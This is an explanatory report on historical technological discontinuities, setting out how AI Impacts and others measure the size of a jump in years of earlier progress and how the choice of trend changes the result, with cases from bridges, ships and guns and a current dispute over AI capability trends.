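# Technological discontinuities and how to measure their size in historical data

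## What counts as a technological discontinuity

A technological discontinuity is an abrupt advance that raises some measure of performance far above the level expected from earlier progress. Most technical progress comes in small steps, with each new ship or explosive performing slightly better than the last. Occasionally, a single step equals decades of ordinary progress. Management scholars have studied these discontinuities since at least the 1980s to learn how they affect firms. More recently, researchers concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) have collected historical examples to judge how suddenly AI might advance.

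The George Washington Bridge, between New York City and New Jersey, is a clear example of a technological discontinuity. Engineers compare suspension bridges by their span, the distance between two neighbouring supports. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that the record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over a century at the earlier average rate but took two years.

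Bridge spans have grown unevenly, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, regards the George Washington Bridge's span as the only one clearly out of line with what came before. She is unsure why it was so long. The designers used a new theory that let them leave out the usual stiffening trusses, and the bridge now carries more motor traffic than any other, so an exceptional span may have been worth paying for.

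The metric is the quantity being tracked, here the length of the longest suspension span. A record series lists the best value reached so far, by date, so it leaves out bridges with spans shorter than the record at the time. The trend is the line or curve that best describes the series up to a given date. The previous rate is the average speed of progress along that trend, 3.8 metres a year for the bridges. A discontinuity, or jump, is a new record far above the extension of the trend.

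AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the largest collection of historical cases, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the advance came than it would have at the previous rate of progress. A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one of a hundred years or more is large. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier record regular enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation of it. By these criteria, the George Washington Bridge is a large and robust discontinuity.

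A discontinuity is a jump in a particular metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight candidate metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton. They include the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers. A machine can cause a jump in the first of these metrics and barely change the others, so whether the cotton gin was a discontinuity depends on the metric chosen.

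A discontinuity also needs an earlier trend to be measured against. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because the previous rate of progress was zero, that step equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities) treats such beginnings separately, because every metric that starts at zero must have one. In its historical work, AI Impacts likewise does not assess a record with fewer than two earlier data points, since there is no prior trend to compare it with.

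### Other meanings of the word

Management research usually uses "technological discontinuity" in a different sense. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson gave the standard definition in 1986: an advance so significant that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive" (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*). Tushman and Anderson sorted these advances by their effect on the skills of existing firms. Competence-enhancing discontinuities build on what firms already know, while competence-destroying ones require new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product.

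This definition compares a new technology with its rivals on the market, whereas measuring a jump compares it with its own past. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a new technology may improve steadily for twenty years until the old one cannot compete, without a single jump in the record series.

Major advances can leave firms' existing skills intact, as they did in the airline industry. Tushman and Anderson tested their ideas on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, and AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, reports that the airline industry had no competence-destroying innovations.

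A new technology can also make established firms' skills obsolete without a jump in performance. In Rothaermel and Hill's account, electronic calculators did this to the whole set of competences that makers of electromechanical calculators had built up. Their engineering knowledge lost its value, and so did their sales and repair networks, because the new machines were reliable enough to need no servicing and ordinary office suppliers could sell them. This did not require a leap in calculating performance. EDUCAUSE's *The Dynamics of Innovation*, using the vanished trade in natural ice as its example, describes a common pattern in which the established technology still offers better performance or cost when the challenger first appears. If the challenger then improves steadily until it passes the record, it can ruin the old firms while the record series shows at most a change in slope.

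A firm's fate also does not show whether its skills became obsolete. Rothaermel and Hill followed four industries over 26 years, each of which went through a competence-destroying discontinuity. Established firms tended to decline when newcomers could buy everything they needed besides the new technology, such as general-purpose factory equipment, on the open market. But they tended to do better than before when selling the product took specialised assets that they already held. Pharmaceutical companies, for instance, formed alliances with the biotechnology start-ups that had overtaken them in the laboratory.

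In 1990, Anderson and Tushman described discontinuities as part of a cycle, using the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers. A discontinuity begins an "era of ferment", in which rival designs compete until one becomes the dominant design. Small improvements then follow until the next discontinuity. Across the three industries, most of the technical progress happened during eras of ferment, and the design that started an era never became the dominant one. In this literature, then, a discontinuity starts a process that may last years, with much of the gain arriving later, whereas a jump is a single entry in a record series.

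Ehrnberg (1995) reviewed the literature in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities* and found great confusion about what is supposed to change discontinuously. Most of the researchers who defined the change in terms of competences did not report how they had measured its degree, although they all set out to study major changes.

Her doctoral thesis, *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics* (1996), defines a discontinuity as a substantial change in the set of technological competences needed to design and produce a product, "often" with a significant change in the ratio of price to performance. Tushman and Anderson define a discontinuity by the advance itself and then consider its effect on skills, so an advance that left the required skills largely unchanged would meet their definition but not hers.

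The word "often" also matters, because makers can need the new competences well before most buyers see a better bargain. Her main case is the machine-tool industry's shift from conventional tools to numerically controlled ones, which follow coded instructions. The thesis divides such a shift into phases and singles out a later technical change that opens the mass market. That change may not come until some bottleneck component improves. *Indicators of Discontinuous Technological-Change* (Ehrnberg and Jacobsson, 1997) examined whether a set of indicators could give warning of it.

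The thesis proposes patents as one possible indicator of a change that happens elsewhere. A fourth usage treats a break in the patent record as the discontinuity itself, meaning that new inventions begin to draw on a different body of earlier knowledge. This can also happen without a jump. Transatlantic cables were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards, which required very different engineering, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years' progress in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018.

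The most likely example of a jump without new knowledge is the Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous known record, also set by a German gun, was around one mile. Grace suspects that such a weapon had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. If she is right, the altitude record jumped because an army wanted an unusual weapon, rather than because gunmakers had learned much.

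In the rest of this report, "discontinuity" means a jump in measured performance, the only one of the four usages that anyone with a record series can check.

### Jumps and importance

An important invention does not always produce a discontinuity, as penicillin shows. AI Impacts looked at deaths from syphilis in the United States, since syphilis was one of the drug's main early uses, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1916 and 2015. Deaths did fall steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in broad use. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Grace reports that penicillin does not seem to have cured patients much better than the earlier drug did when they actually took it, though penicillin was far less unpleasant to take. A measure of the whole burden of treatment might show a larger jump,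 but AI Impacts found no ready figures for one, and its rough impression was that treatment had already been improving radically.

Many histories credit Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 with transforming the American cotton industry. It appears to be a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton ginned per person per day, but Grace does not count the jump as robust because the data are poor and the trend is noisy. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like far bigger jumps on the same metric, although gaps in the early records could easily explain that. American cotton production seems to have grown just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

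Some very large jumps had little practical effect. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Assuming ship size follows an exponential trend, AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of its time. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it to new owners, who used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun was also of little use as a weapon, because it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not hit anything smaller than a city.

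Some discontinuities are also important developments. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But of the jumps of more than ten years that AI Impacts had documented at an earlier stage of its work, it thought only nuclear weapons were arguably "very important". The others were high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Grace's impression from the fuller collection is that fame and discontinuity are loosely connected, but she adds that nobody has checked this systematically.

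### Who measures jumps, and why

The management scholars wanted to explain why successful companies fail when technology changes. The Open University's *Disruptive innovation* presents Tushman and Anderson's distinction as a proposal that how well a firm innovates depends on whether the innovation enhances or destroys what the firm is good at. Utterback's *Radical Innovation* (1993) likewise ties technological discontinuities to the long-term survival of established firms. Skills are the natural thing to look at for that purpose, and there is no need to measure how many years ahead of trend a new product came.

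Discover magazine describes AI Impacts as an initiative founded by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in the same city. The project began publishing on discontinuities in February 2015 and released its main results in April 2020. In between, its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and members of the public, whom they offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. They examined 38 trends, most of which they chose because a jump seemed likely.

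They wanted to know whether AI is likely to jump forward on its way to human-level ability. They planned to find out how common jumps have been in other technologies, use that as a starting estimate, and then adjust it for whatever is special about AI. The circumstances of past jumps would help with the adjustment. For example, if someone argues that AI will jump because its progress depends on a few deep insights, one can check whether insight-driven fields have jumped before.

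The likelihood of a large jump in AI progress affects what to prepare for. In the project's view, such a jump would make advanced AI more likely to shift power sharply, to arrive sooner than forecasters predict and to be dangerous. Some of the scenarios that worry people most, such as one group gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, arguably require a large jump. If jumps are likely, research should focus more on early warning and preparation and less on estimating when present trends will reach human level. A forecaster who relies on a trend mainly needs to know how early the event could come, which a jump's size in years measures directly.

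## Expressing the size of a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts calculates the size of a jump from three entries in the record series: a starting record, the last record before the advance, and the advance itself. Call their values y₀, y₁ and y₂, and their dates t₀, t₁ and t₂. If progress has followed a straight line, the previous rate is the average gain per year between the starting record and the last one:

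previous rate = (y₁ − y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

The size of the jump is the number of years the new gain would have taken at that rate, minus the years it actually took:

size in years = (y₂ − y₁) / previous rate − (t₂ − t₁)

AI Impacts illustrates the calculation with an invented metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At 2 units a year, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is equal to 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

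That figure is also how many years early the development came. If the old trend had continued from 600, the metric would have reached 610 after five years and 800 after a hundred. It reached 800 in year five, 95 years early. In general, the old trend would reach the new value y₂ at the date t₁ + (y₂ − y₁) / previous rate, and subtracting the actual date t₂ gives the formula above.

On a graph with time along the bottom, the size in years is the horizontal distance between the new point and the extended trend. The vertical distance, 190 units in the example, is the more familiar way to describe a gap. Statisticians have also used the horizontal distance, which Sicherl (2011) calls "time distance". Sicherl measures it at a given level of the variable and recommends it as an easily understood complement to existing methods. He compares different time series, whereas AI Impacts compares a series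 with the extension of its own past trend.

Many metrics grow by a roughly constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. For such an exponential trend, the calculation is the same except that logarithms replace the values:

previous growth rate = ln(y₁ / y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

size in years = ln(y₂ / y₁) / previous growth rate − (t₂ − t₁)

### The George Washington Bridge worked through

The table lists the longest bridge spans of any type from 1826 until the George Washington Bridge opened.

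| Year | Bridge | Span (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1826 | Menai | 176 |
| 1834 | Great Suspension Bridge, Fribourg | 271 |
| 1849 | Wheeling | 308 |
| 1851 | Queenston–Lewiston | 317 |
| 1866 | John A. Roebling | 322 |
| 1869 | Niagara Clifton | 384 |
| 1883 | Brooklyn | 486 |
| 1890 | Forth | 521 |
| 1917 | Quebec | 549 |
| 1929 | Ambassador | 564 |
| 1931 | George Washington | 1,067 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* takes most of its data from Wikipedia lists, which the researchers did not check for accuracy. Accounts from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) support the two entries that matter most. ASCE's *George Washington Bridge* gives a centre span of 3,500 feet (1,067 metres) and calls it "virtually double" the span of its largest predecessor. ASCE's *Menai Suspension Bridge* confirms that the Menai bridge had the world's longest span when it was completed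 in 1826.

From 1826 to 1929 the record grew by 388 metres in 103 years, or 3.77 metres a year. At that rate, the next 503 metres would have taken about 133.5 years, and the record would have reached 1,067 metres in 2062. The increase actually took two years, so the jump equals about 132 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is the figure AI Impacts published.

An exponential trend gives a much smaller jump. Over the same 103 years the record grew by about 1.1% a year, doubling every 61 years. The new span was 1.89 times the old one, a gain that takes about 56 years at that growth rate. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of 54 years. The exponential curve would have reached 1,067 metres in 1985.

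The bridge is therefore a large discontinuity on the linear trend and a moderate one on the exponential trend. With the same three records, the exponential trend always gives the lower figure, because an exponential curve through the first two records keeps getting steeper and reaches the third value sooner than a straight line does. AI Impacts used the linear trend for bridges, but warned that spans have followed neither shape closely and that the sizes depend on the trend chosen.

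The calculation does not use the eight records between 1826 and 1929. AI Impacts takes the average between two end points instead of fitting a line to all the data, and relies on the researcher to pick a period over which that average is representative. This makes the arithmetic easy to check. The series for suspension bridges alone excludes the Forth and Quebec bridges, which are cantilever bridges, but gives the same answer because its end points are still the Menai and Ambassador bridges.

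The shortcut could mislead if the last record were unusually high or low, but here it makes little difference. A least-squares line, the straight line that best fits all ten earlier records, has a slope of 3.76 metres a year, almost exactly the end-point average. However, in 1929 the line is about 42 metres above the Ambassador Bridge's span, so it reaches 1,067 metres somewhat sooner, in 2051. Measured against this line, the George Washington Bridge came about 120 years early, which is still a large discontinuity.

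### Which advances qualify

The calculation needs at least two earlier records, but two records can't show whether progress was regular. For example, AI Impacts had only two earlier crossings to compare with the speed of Columbus's second voyage across the Atlantic, in 1493. The formula gives a jump of 1,465 years, which AI Impacts does not count as robust.

The researchers also leave out an advance if they suspect that earlier records are missing, or if its value is too ambiguous. When a source gives a range, such as 10 to 12, they generally enter the lower figure. If they know only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015. Both choices shrink the measured jump by making the advance look smaller or later. But an understated record makes the next jump look bigger, so the researchers may note the higher figure where it would change the result for the next advance.

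A related series can sometimes stand in for missing records. To judge the *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts needed a long series for the world's largest ships, but it had one only for the British Royal Navy's largest warships. The world's largest ship is always at least as large as the navy's largest, and AI Impacts reports that it was only about 4% larger three years before the *Great Eastern*. Since the world record started at or above the navy's and ended only slightly above it, the world record cannot have grown much faster than the navy's.

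The navy's record rose from 2,500 tons of displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside) in 1637 to 6,065 tons in 1855, or about 0.4% a year. The *Great Eastern*, in 1858, displaced 32,160 tons. At the navy's rate, ships would have taken about 410 years after 1855 to reach that size. The *Great Eastern* reached it in three, so it represents a jump of roughly 400 years of earlier progress.

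AI Impacts applies its thresholds of 10 and 100 years after subtracting the time that passed. It calls any jump of at least ten years substantial, whether moderate or large. These thresholds are round numbers, and the choice of trend can move a jump close to one of them to the other side. The steamship *Oregon* crossed the Atlantic at an average of 18.6 knots in 1884, about 8% faster than the previous record. On a linear trend, that is a jump of almost exactly ten years, so it qualifies as moderate. On an exponential trend through the same records, it is about eight years, which is too small to qualify as substantial.

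The subtraction also means that catching up after a standstill does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose the invented metric had stayed at 600 units for 100 years and then jumped to 800. The jump still represents 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero years. The change would have been sudden, but the metric would have reached 800 on the date implied by the old trend.

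Subtracting the years since the previous record prevents long gaps between records from producing many false jumps. A record series changes only when somebody breaks the record, so every entry after a quiet period contains several years' worth of progress. The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, for example, took the record in 1998, 17 years after the previous holder. Its extra length was worth about 73 years of earlier progress, from which AI Impacts subtracts the 17 years to get a jump of 56.

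A new record can be well ahead of the past trend even after centuries without progress. The Washington Monument reached 169 metres in 1884, breaking the record of 160 metres that Lincoln Cathedral had set in 1311. Since about 10,000 BC, the record had risen by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year, so the monument's extra nine metres or so represented about 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years between the two records leaves a jump of 106 years, which is large by the threshold even though the monument was only 6% taller than the cathedral. AI Impacts does not treat this jump as robust either.

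### Other units

The simplest alternative is the ratio of the new record to the old one, which is 1.89 for the George Washington Bridge. Calculating this ratio doesn't require a trend, so it doesn't depend on whether progress was linear or exponential.

Expressing a jump in years of earlier progress requires choosing a predecessor. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes the bridge's main span as over twice the length of any previous suspension bridge. That is correct for the 1924 design it discusses, because the longest suspension span was then 497 metres. When the George Washington Bridge opened seven years later, the Ambassador Bridge had raised the record and the ratio had fallen below two.

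A ratio also leaves out how fast the metric had been improving. In 1834, the Great Suspension Bridge at Fribourg, in Switzerland, made the record 1.54 times as long, a smaller ratio than the George Washington Bridge's. Yet AI Impacts puts the Fribourg jump at 403 years of earlier progress, three times the figure for the later bridge. The jump equalled so many years because the record had grown by only about 23 centimetres a year between 1377 and 1826, the period that AI Impacts used as the earlier trend.

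Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero. In 1987 the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose from 35 to 93 kelvin. The ratio is 2.7 in kelvin, which start at absolute zero, but it is meaningless in degrees Celsius, where both temperatures are negative. Measured against a linear trend, the jump equals 140 years of earlier progress on either scale. An exponential trend also requires a true zero, because it assumes growth by a constant ratio each year.

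A second alternative is to measure the jump as a share of all progress in the series. The longest span grew from 32 metres, a Roman arch of 27 BC, to 1,991 metres in 1998. The George Washington Bridge added 503 metres, or 26% of the increase. In 1931, when the bridge was the latest entry in the series, its share was 49%. The share has since fallen by about half only because later bridges were longer. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the bridge's share of progress up to 1998 is 15%.

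The share is more useful for describing a whole collection of trends. Large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in the trends that AI Impacts studied, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Grace reads this as roughly the chance that a given level of progress arrived in such a jump. The corresponding annual rate is only about 0.1%. The share is relevant to whether a particular milestone will arrive abruptly, while the annual rate is relevant to whether a jump will happen next year. Neither figure shows how early the milestone might come.

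A statistician might prefer to divide the distance from the trend by the trend's usual error. The spans of the ten bridges before the George Washington Bridge are typically about 40 metres from the least-squares trend line. The new span was about 450 metres above it, or eleven times the usual error. Unlike a size in years, this measure accounts for how irregular the earlier records were, and it helps explain why the bridge stands out in such an uneven history.

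But the size of a jump in units of the usual error depends as much on the smoothness of the series as on the advance. Grace found that progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point in 2008 just four years ahead of the trend stands out. Measured this way, that point might look larger than a forty-year jump in a noisy series. It would also be a mistake to convert "eleven times the usual error" into a tiny probability when there are ten records and each had to beat the one before. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years and separately uses a researcher's judgement to decide whether it is robust.

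### The case for years

Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare technologies measured in metres, knots and kelvin, and shows how late a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been. Someone who extended the earlier linear trend in 1929 would have predicted a bridge span of 1,067 metres about 132 years too late. A ratio of 1.89 or a share of 26% cannot be converted into a date without the trend. The drawback of using years is that the same gain equals fewer years of progress in a field that was already improving quickly.

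Treating the size of a jump as a forecasting error assumes that the forecaster had the full series of records and extended it as AI Impacts did. Korzekwa points out that describing what happened is a different task from testing how well people could have predicted it, although both usually lead to the same calculation. For example, people were building bridges in many parts of the world, and he thinks that probably nobody at the time had all the figures researchers can now collect.

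Estimates of the same jump can differ widely depending on the trend used, as they do for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. The flight averaged 106 knots, compared with 26 for the fastest ship until then. AI Impacts published a jump of 351 years, based on a linear trend in ship speeds up to 1909. An exponential trend through the same records gives about 100 years. Korzekwa notes that nobody could yet tell whether ship speeds were growing linearly or exponentially, and that a forecaster who assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by far fewer years. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and with those included he estimates that ships would have needed 500 years to match the flight's speed.

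AI Impacts has mostly chosen to describe what happened. Korzekwa explains that descriptions are easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and that they do not require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. He accepts that they can mislead, as with the transatlantic telegraph. The first cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, and the second, in 1866, was another of about 1,335 years. But the first cable had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day. A forecaster working between the two would have done better to estimate how soon somebody would pay for another attempt than to extrapolate from earlier records.

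## Deciding what the past trend was

To calculate a previous rate, a researcher has to decide whether past progress followed a straight line or a curve, how far back to look, and which recorded values to believe. Depending on these decisions, the same advance can be measured as a jump of 400 years or 11 years.

AI Impacts reconsiders the trend at each new record. It treats progress as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow another shape, and does not generally look for a better-fitting curve. Its researchers usually call a series linear if it does not bend upwards, but lean towards an exponential when in doubt. They then pick the period that seems to describe recent progress. If a metric was almost flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a record set in 1992 with a straight line from 1967, rather than with an exponential from 1900. They usually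 do not start a new trend after a single jump. As with the bridges, they use the average rate between the period's end points instead of a line of best fit.

Favouring an exponential trend over a linear one makes jumps smaller for a rising number, such as a bridge span, but larger for a falling one. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere studied the record time for travelling around the world, which fell by 525 days in 1870 as liners and trains replaced big expeditions. That drop equals 740 years of earlier progress if the past trend was linear, and 1,986 years if it was exponential. The exponential gives a larger figure because it flattens out as it falls, so it takes longer to reach the new value. However, a straight line eventually predicts negative travel times.

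The choice of trend can also decide whether an advance counts as a discontinuity. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of Sempere's linear trend and 27.5 years ahead of his exponential one.

### The *Great Eastern*

The figure of about 400 years for the *Great Eastern* comes from an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* gives 407 years for displacement and 416 years for "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width.

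Grace presents the 400 years as the result of assuming either linear or exponential growth, but assuming linear growth gives a far larger figure. The navy's record displacement rose by 3,565 tons between 1637 and 1855, or about 16 tons a year. The *Great Eastern* displaced 26,095 tons more than the record of 1855, which is nearly 1,600 years of progress at that rate.

The starting date also affects the result. Warships grew faster in the nineteenth century than before, so an exponential that starts in 1804 or 1839 gives a smaller jump. The table compares these options using AI Impacts' displacement figures. AI Impacts published the second and last results, and the others come from applying its formula to the same records.

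| Trend in the navy's record displacement | Size of the jump (years) |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1637 | 1,593 |
| Exponential from 1637 | 407 |
| Exponential from 1804 | 229 |
| Exponential from 1839 | 151 |
| Hyperbola | 13 |

The ship is a large discontinuity on every trend except the hyperbola, a curve that rises more and more steeply as it approaches a fixed date. AI Impacts tried this shape because warships had grown faster than an exponential would suggest. It found that one divided by the cube of a ship's tonnage (in builder's old measurement) fell in roughly a straight line, which gives:

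tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. A falling straight line must reach zero at some date, in this case about 1869. As one divided by the cube of tonnage approaches zero, tonnage grows without limit. Each doubling of tonnage takes seven-eighths of the time remaining before 1869.

The curve therefore passes through every possible ship size before 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than about 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* was about 11 years early by tonnage, and a ship ten times as large would have been early by almost the same amount. For displacement, the limit comes about two years later, which is why the *Great Eastern* was 13 years early by that measure.

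The *Great Eastern* was far larger than the hyperbola predicted, even though it was only a small number of years ahead. The navy's record stood at 3,759 tons in 1852, and a hyperbola through that point gives about 4,350 tons for 1858. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, more than five times as much. This close to the limit, the number of years is a very poor measure of how unusual a ship was.

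Later ships also count against the hyperbola. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. AI Impacts does not know why ship size would have grown hyperbolically, and notes that exponential growth is much more common in technology.

The same curve removes every jump of more than ten years from the navy's own series. One of them was the *Warrior* of 1860, which AI Impacts measures as a 77-year jump in tonnage relative to an exponential trend. It was one of the first two armour-plated, iron-hulled warships, and the largest wooden ships were already straining under their own length. AI Impacts thinks that iron may have allowed an immediate increase in size. That possible mechanism is a reason to take the jump seriously, even though a smooth curve can be drawn through it.

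All of these figures use the navy's record as a stand-in for the world's, which works only if the two were almost equal just before 1858. Navies had a steady reason to build large ships, because they carried more guns and were harder to sink. More directly, the *Persia*, launched three years before the *Great Eastern*, was then the world's largest ship but only slightly bigger than the largest warships. AI Impacts knows of no larger ship built between the two, but finding one would shrink the jump.

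Sempere studied the *Great Eastern* separately, using the lengths of passenger ships. At 211 metres, it was almost twice as long as its predecessors. The first longer ship appeared in 1899, so he put the discontinuity at 41 years, without extending a past trend. This method avoids choosing between a line and a curve, but nobody could have used it before 1899.

The 41-year and 400-year figures differ because shipbuilding sped up after 1858 and reached the *Great Eastern*'s size centuries before the old trend would have. Measuring length instead of weight does not explain the difference. If ships keep the same proportions, an exponential trend gives the same number of years for both, because on a logarithmic scale the growth rate and the jump in length are each a third of those in weight.

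Sempere also had to decide which records to trust. He started his main series in the nineteenth century because earlier ships are poorly documented. He left out the *Thalamegos* of about 200 BC, for example. No European ship exceeded its reported length of 115 metres until the *Great Eastern*, so including it would have kept the European record flat for two thousand years and left no earlier growth rate to compare the *Great Eastern*'s increase with.

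### Land speed and the choice of period

Cars and other land vehicles have set speed records in bursts, so whether the series contains any discontinuities depends on the period chosen for the past trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years when it uses a single straight line for all the records. When it divides the same records into several straight lines, it finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

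The first two came from early jet-propelled cars. Before the second jet car, in 1964, the land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year. From then until 1965 it rose by 164 miles per hour a year. A gain of 20 miles per hour equals 11 years of progress at the slow rate and about six weeks at the fast one.

Grace sees a case for using either the average rate since the first record or the shorter trends. The jet records came so close together that none was far from that average. But the shorter trends are so well defined that someone might reasonably have expected each to continue. A researcher who chooses the period after seeing the new record could therefore create or remove a jump without breaking any rule.

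This series also contains a record whose status was disputed. Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 miles per hour in 1963, but the record was at first unofficial because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. Leaving it out would make the next jet car's jump look bigger by crediting that car with some of Breedlove's gain.

### Judging whether a jump is robust

When a past trend is uncertain, AI Impacts checks whether a jump is robust, meaning that it falls outside every plausible continuation of the earlier data. A short, sparse or uneven series has many plausible continuations, so a new record has to be further from the best guess to be robust. Grace counts 63 events that came at least ten years ahead of her group's best-guess trend, of which only 15 are robust.

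Grace made these judgments herself and lists them in a public spreadsheet. She would not be surprised if closer checking changed her judgment on one or two of the ten large robust events, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

Grace counts the *Great Eastern* as a large robust discontinuity, while acknowledging that a hyperbola cuts the jump to 11 or 13 years. The definition of "robust" does not settle whether the ship qualifies, so a second judge could reasonably disagree. To agree with Grace, the judge would have to reject the hyperbola as a plausible continuation of the past trend, or decide that a ship five times the predicted size is a clear departure even if it came only 11 years early.

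Anyone repeating the judgement would need to know which curves count as plausible, how to choose the period, which records to trust, and how far a record must be from the trend to count as a clear departure. They should also see the earlier records without the new one, since a very large advance makes everything before it look flat on a graph. Two people could then judge the same series separately and report how often they agreed.

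Some evidence suggests that unclear trends affect the results. Grace's group classified ten trends as linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. The jumps may have changed the shape of those ten trends, but a poorly fitting line also creates apparent jumps, and the counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

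Researchers can replace part of this judgement with a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI ability. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each AI model estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch fits each curve to the early data, tests how well it predicts later results, then adds one more observation and repeats. It also checks whether dropping some of the data changes which curve performs best.

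Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. But several accelerating curves predicted well on each measure, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

This method needs at least four or five observations before it can make its first prediction, but AI Impacts sometimes has only two earlier records. It also depends on which curves someone chooses to compare. None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison could not have found that such a curve fitted best.

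### Describing the past or simulating a forecast

The right trend also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Records set after the jump can be used to describe the past, but not to simulate a forecast made at the time. Korzekwa gives three kinds of cases where the two approaches lead to different answers.

Sometimes the shape of a trend is unclear at the time but becomes clear from later records, as with the speed of ships before the first transatlantic flight and the trend before the *Great Eastern*. In 1857 a forecaster could reasonably have extended the hyperbola, but we now know that ships soon stopped following it.

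In other cases, such as bridge spans, probably nobody at the time had all the earlier records. Secrecy can make this worse. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes. Anyone simulating a forecast of explosive power would first have to decide whose knowledge to assume.

In the remaining cases, such as the second transatlantic telegraph cable, knowledge of the particular project is more useful than a graph.

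Korzekwa accepts that good answers about past forecasts might be more valuable to today's forecasters. But he argues that it is easier to start with description and then move to simulation than the other way around, because a description is a reasonable starting point for finding out which forecasting methods would have worked.

AI Impacts' method estimates each previous rate only from earlier records, as a forecaster at the time would have had to, but it uses collections of records that probably no forecaster had.

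### Exponential or S-curve: a current dispute

When a trend is still under way, there are no later records to settle its shape. One example is the trend in AI systems' "50% time horizon", which the research non-profit METR measures. A system's horizon is the time human professionals take to do software tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is an exponential trend.

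Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as they fit an exponential. An S-curve begins like an exponential, rises fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. They fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but placed its inflection point far in the future.

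Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given percentage counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fit the S-curve to the horizon itself, which gives much more weight to the few models with the longest horizons, and they compare the errors on that scale too. They acknowledge that this comparison is not fair and that they test their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

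Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two S-curves, one for the basic ability of AI models and one for "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in steps. They multiply the two curves because, they argue, reasoning is of little use without a strong basic model. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last one passes its inflection point. They estimate the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. If they are right, continued exponential growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

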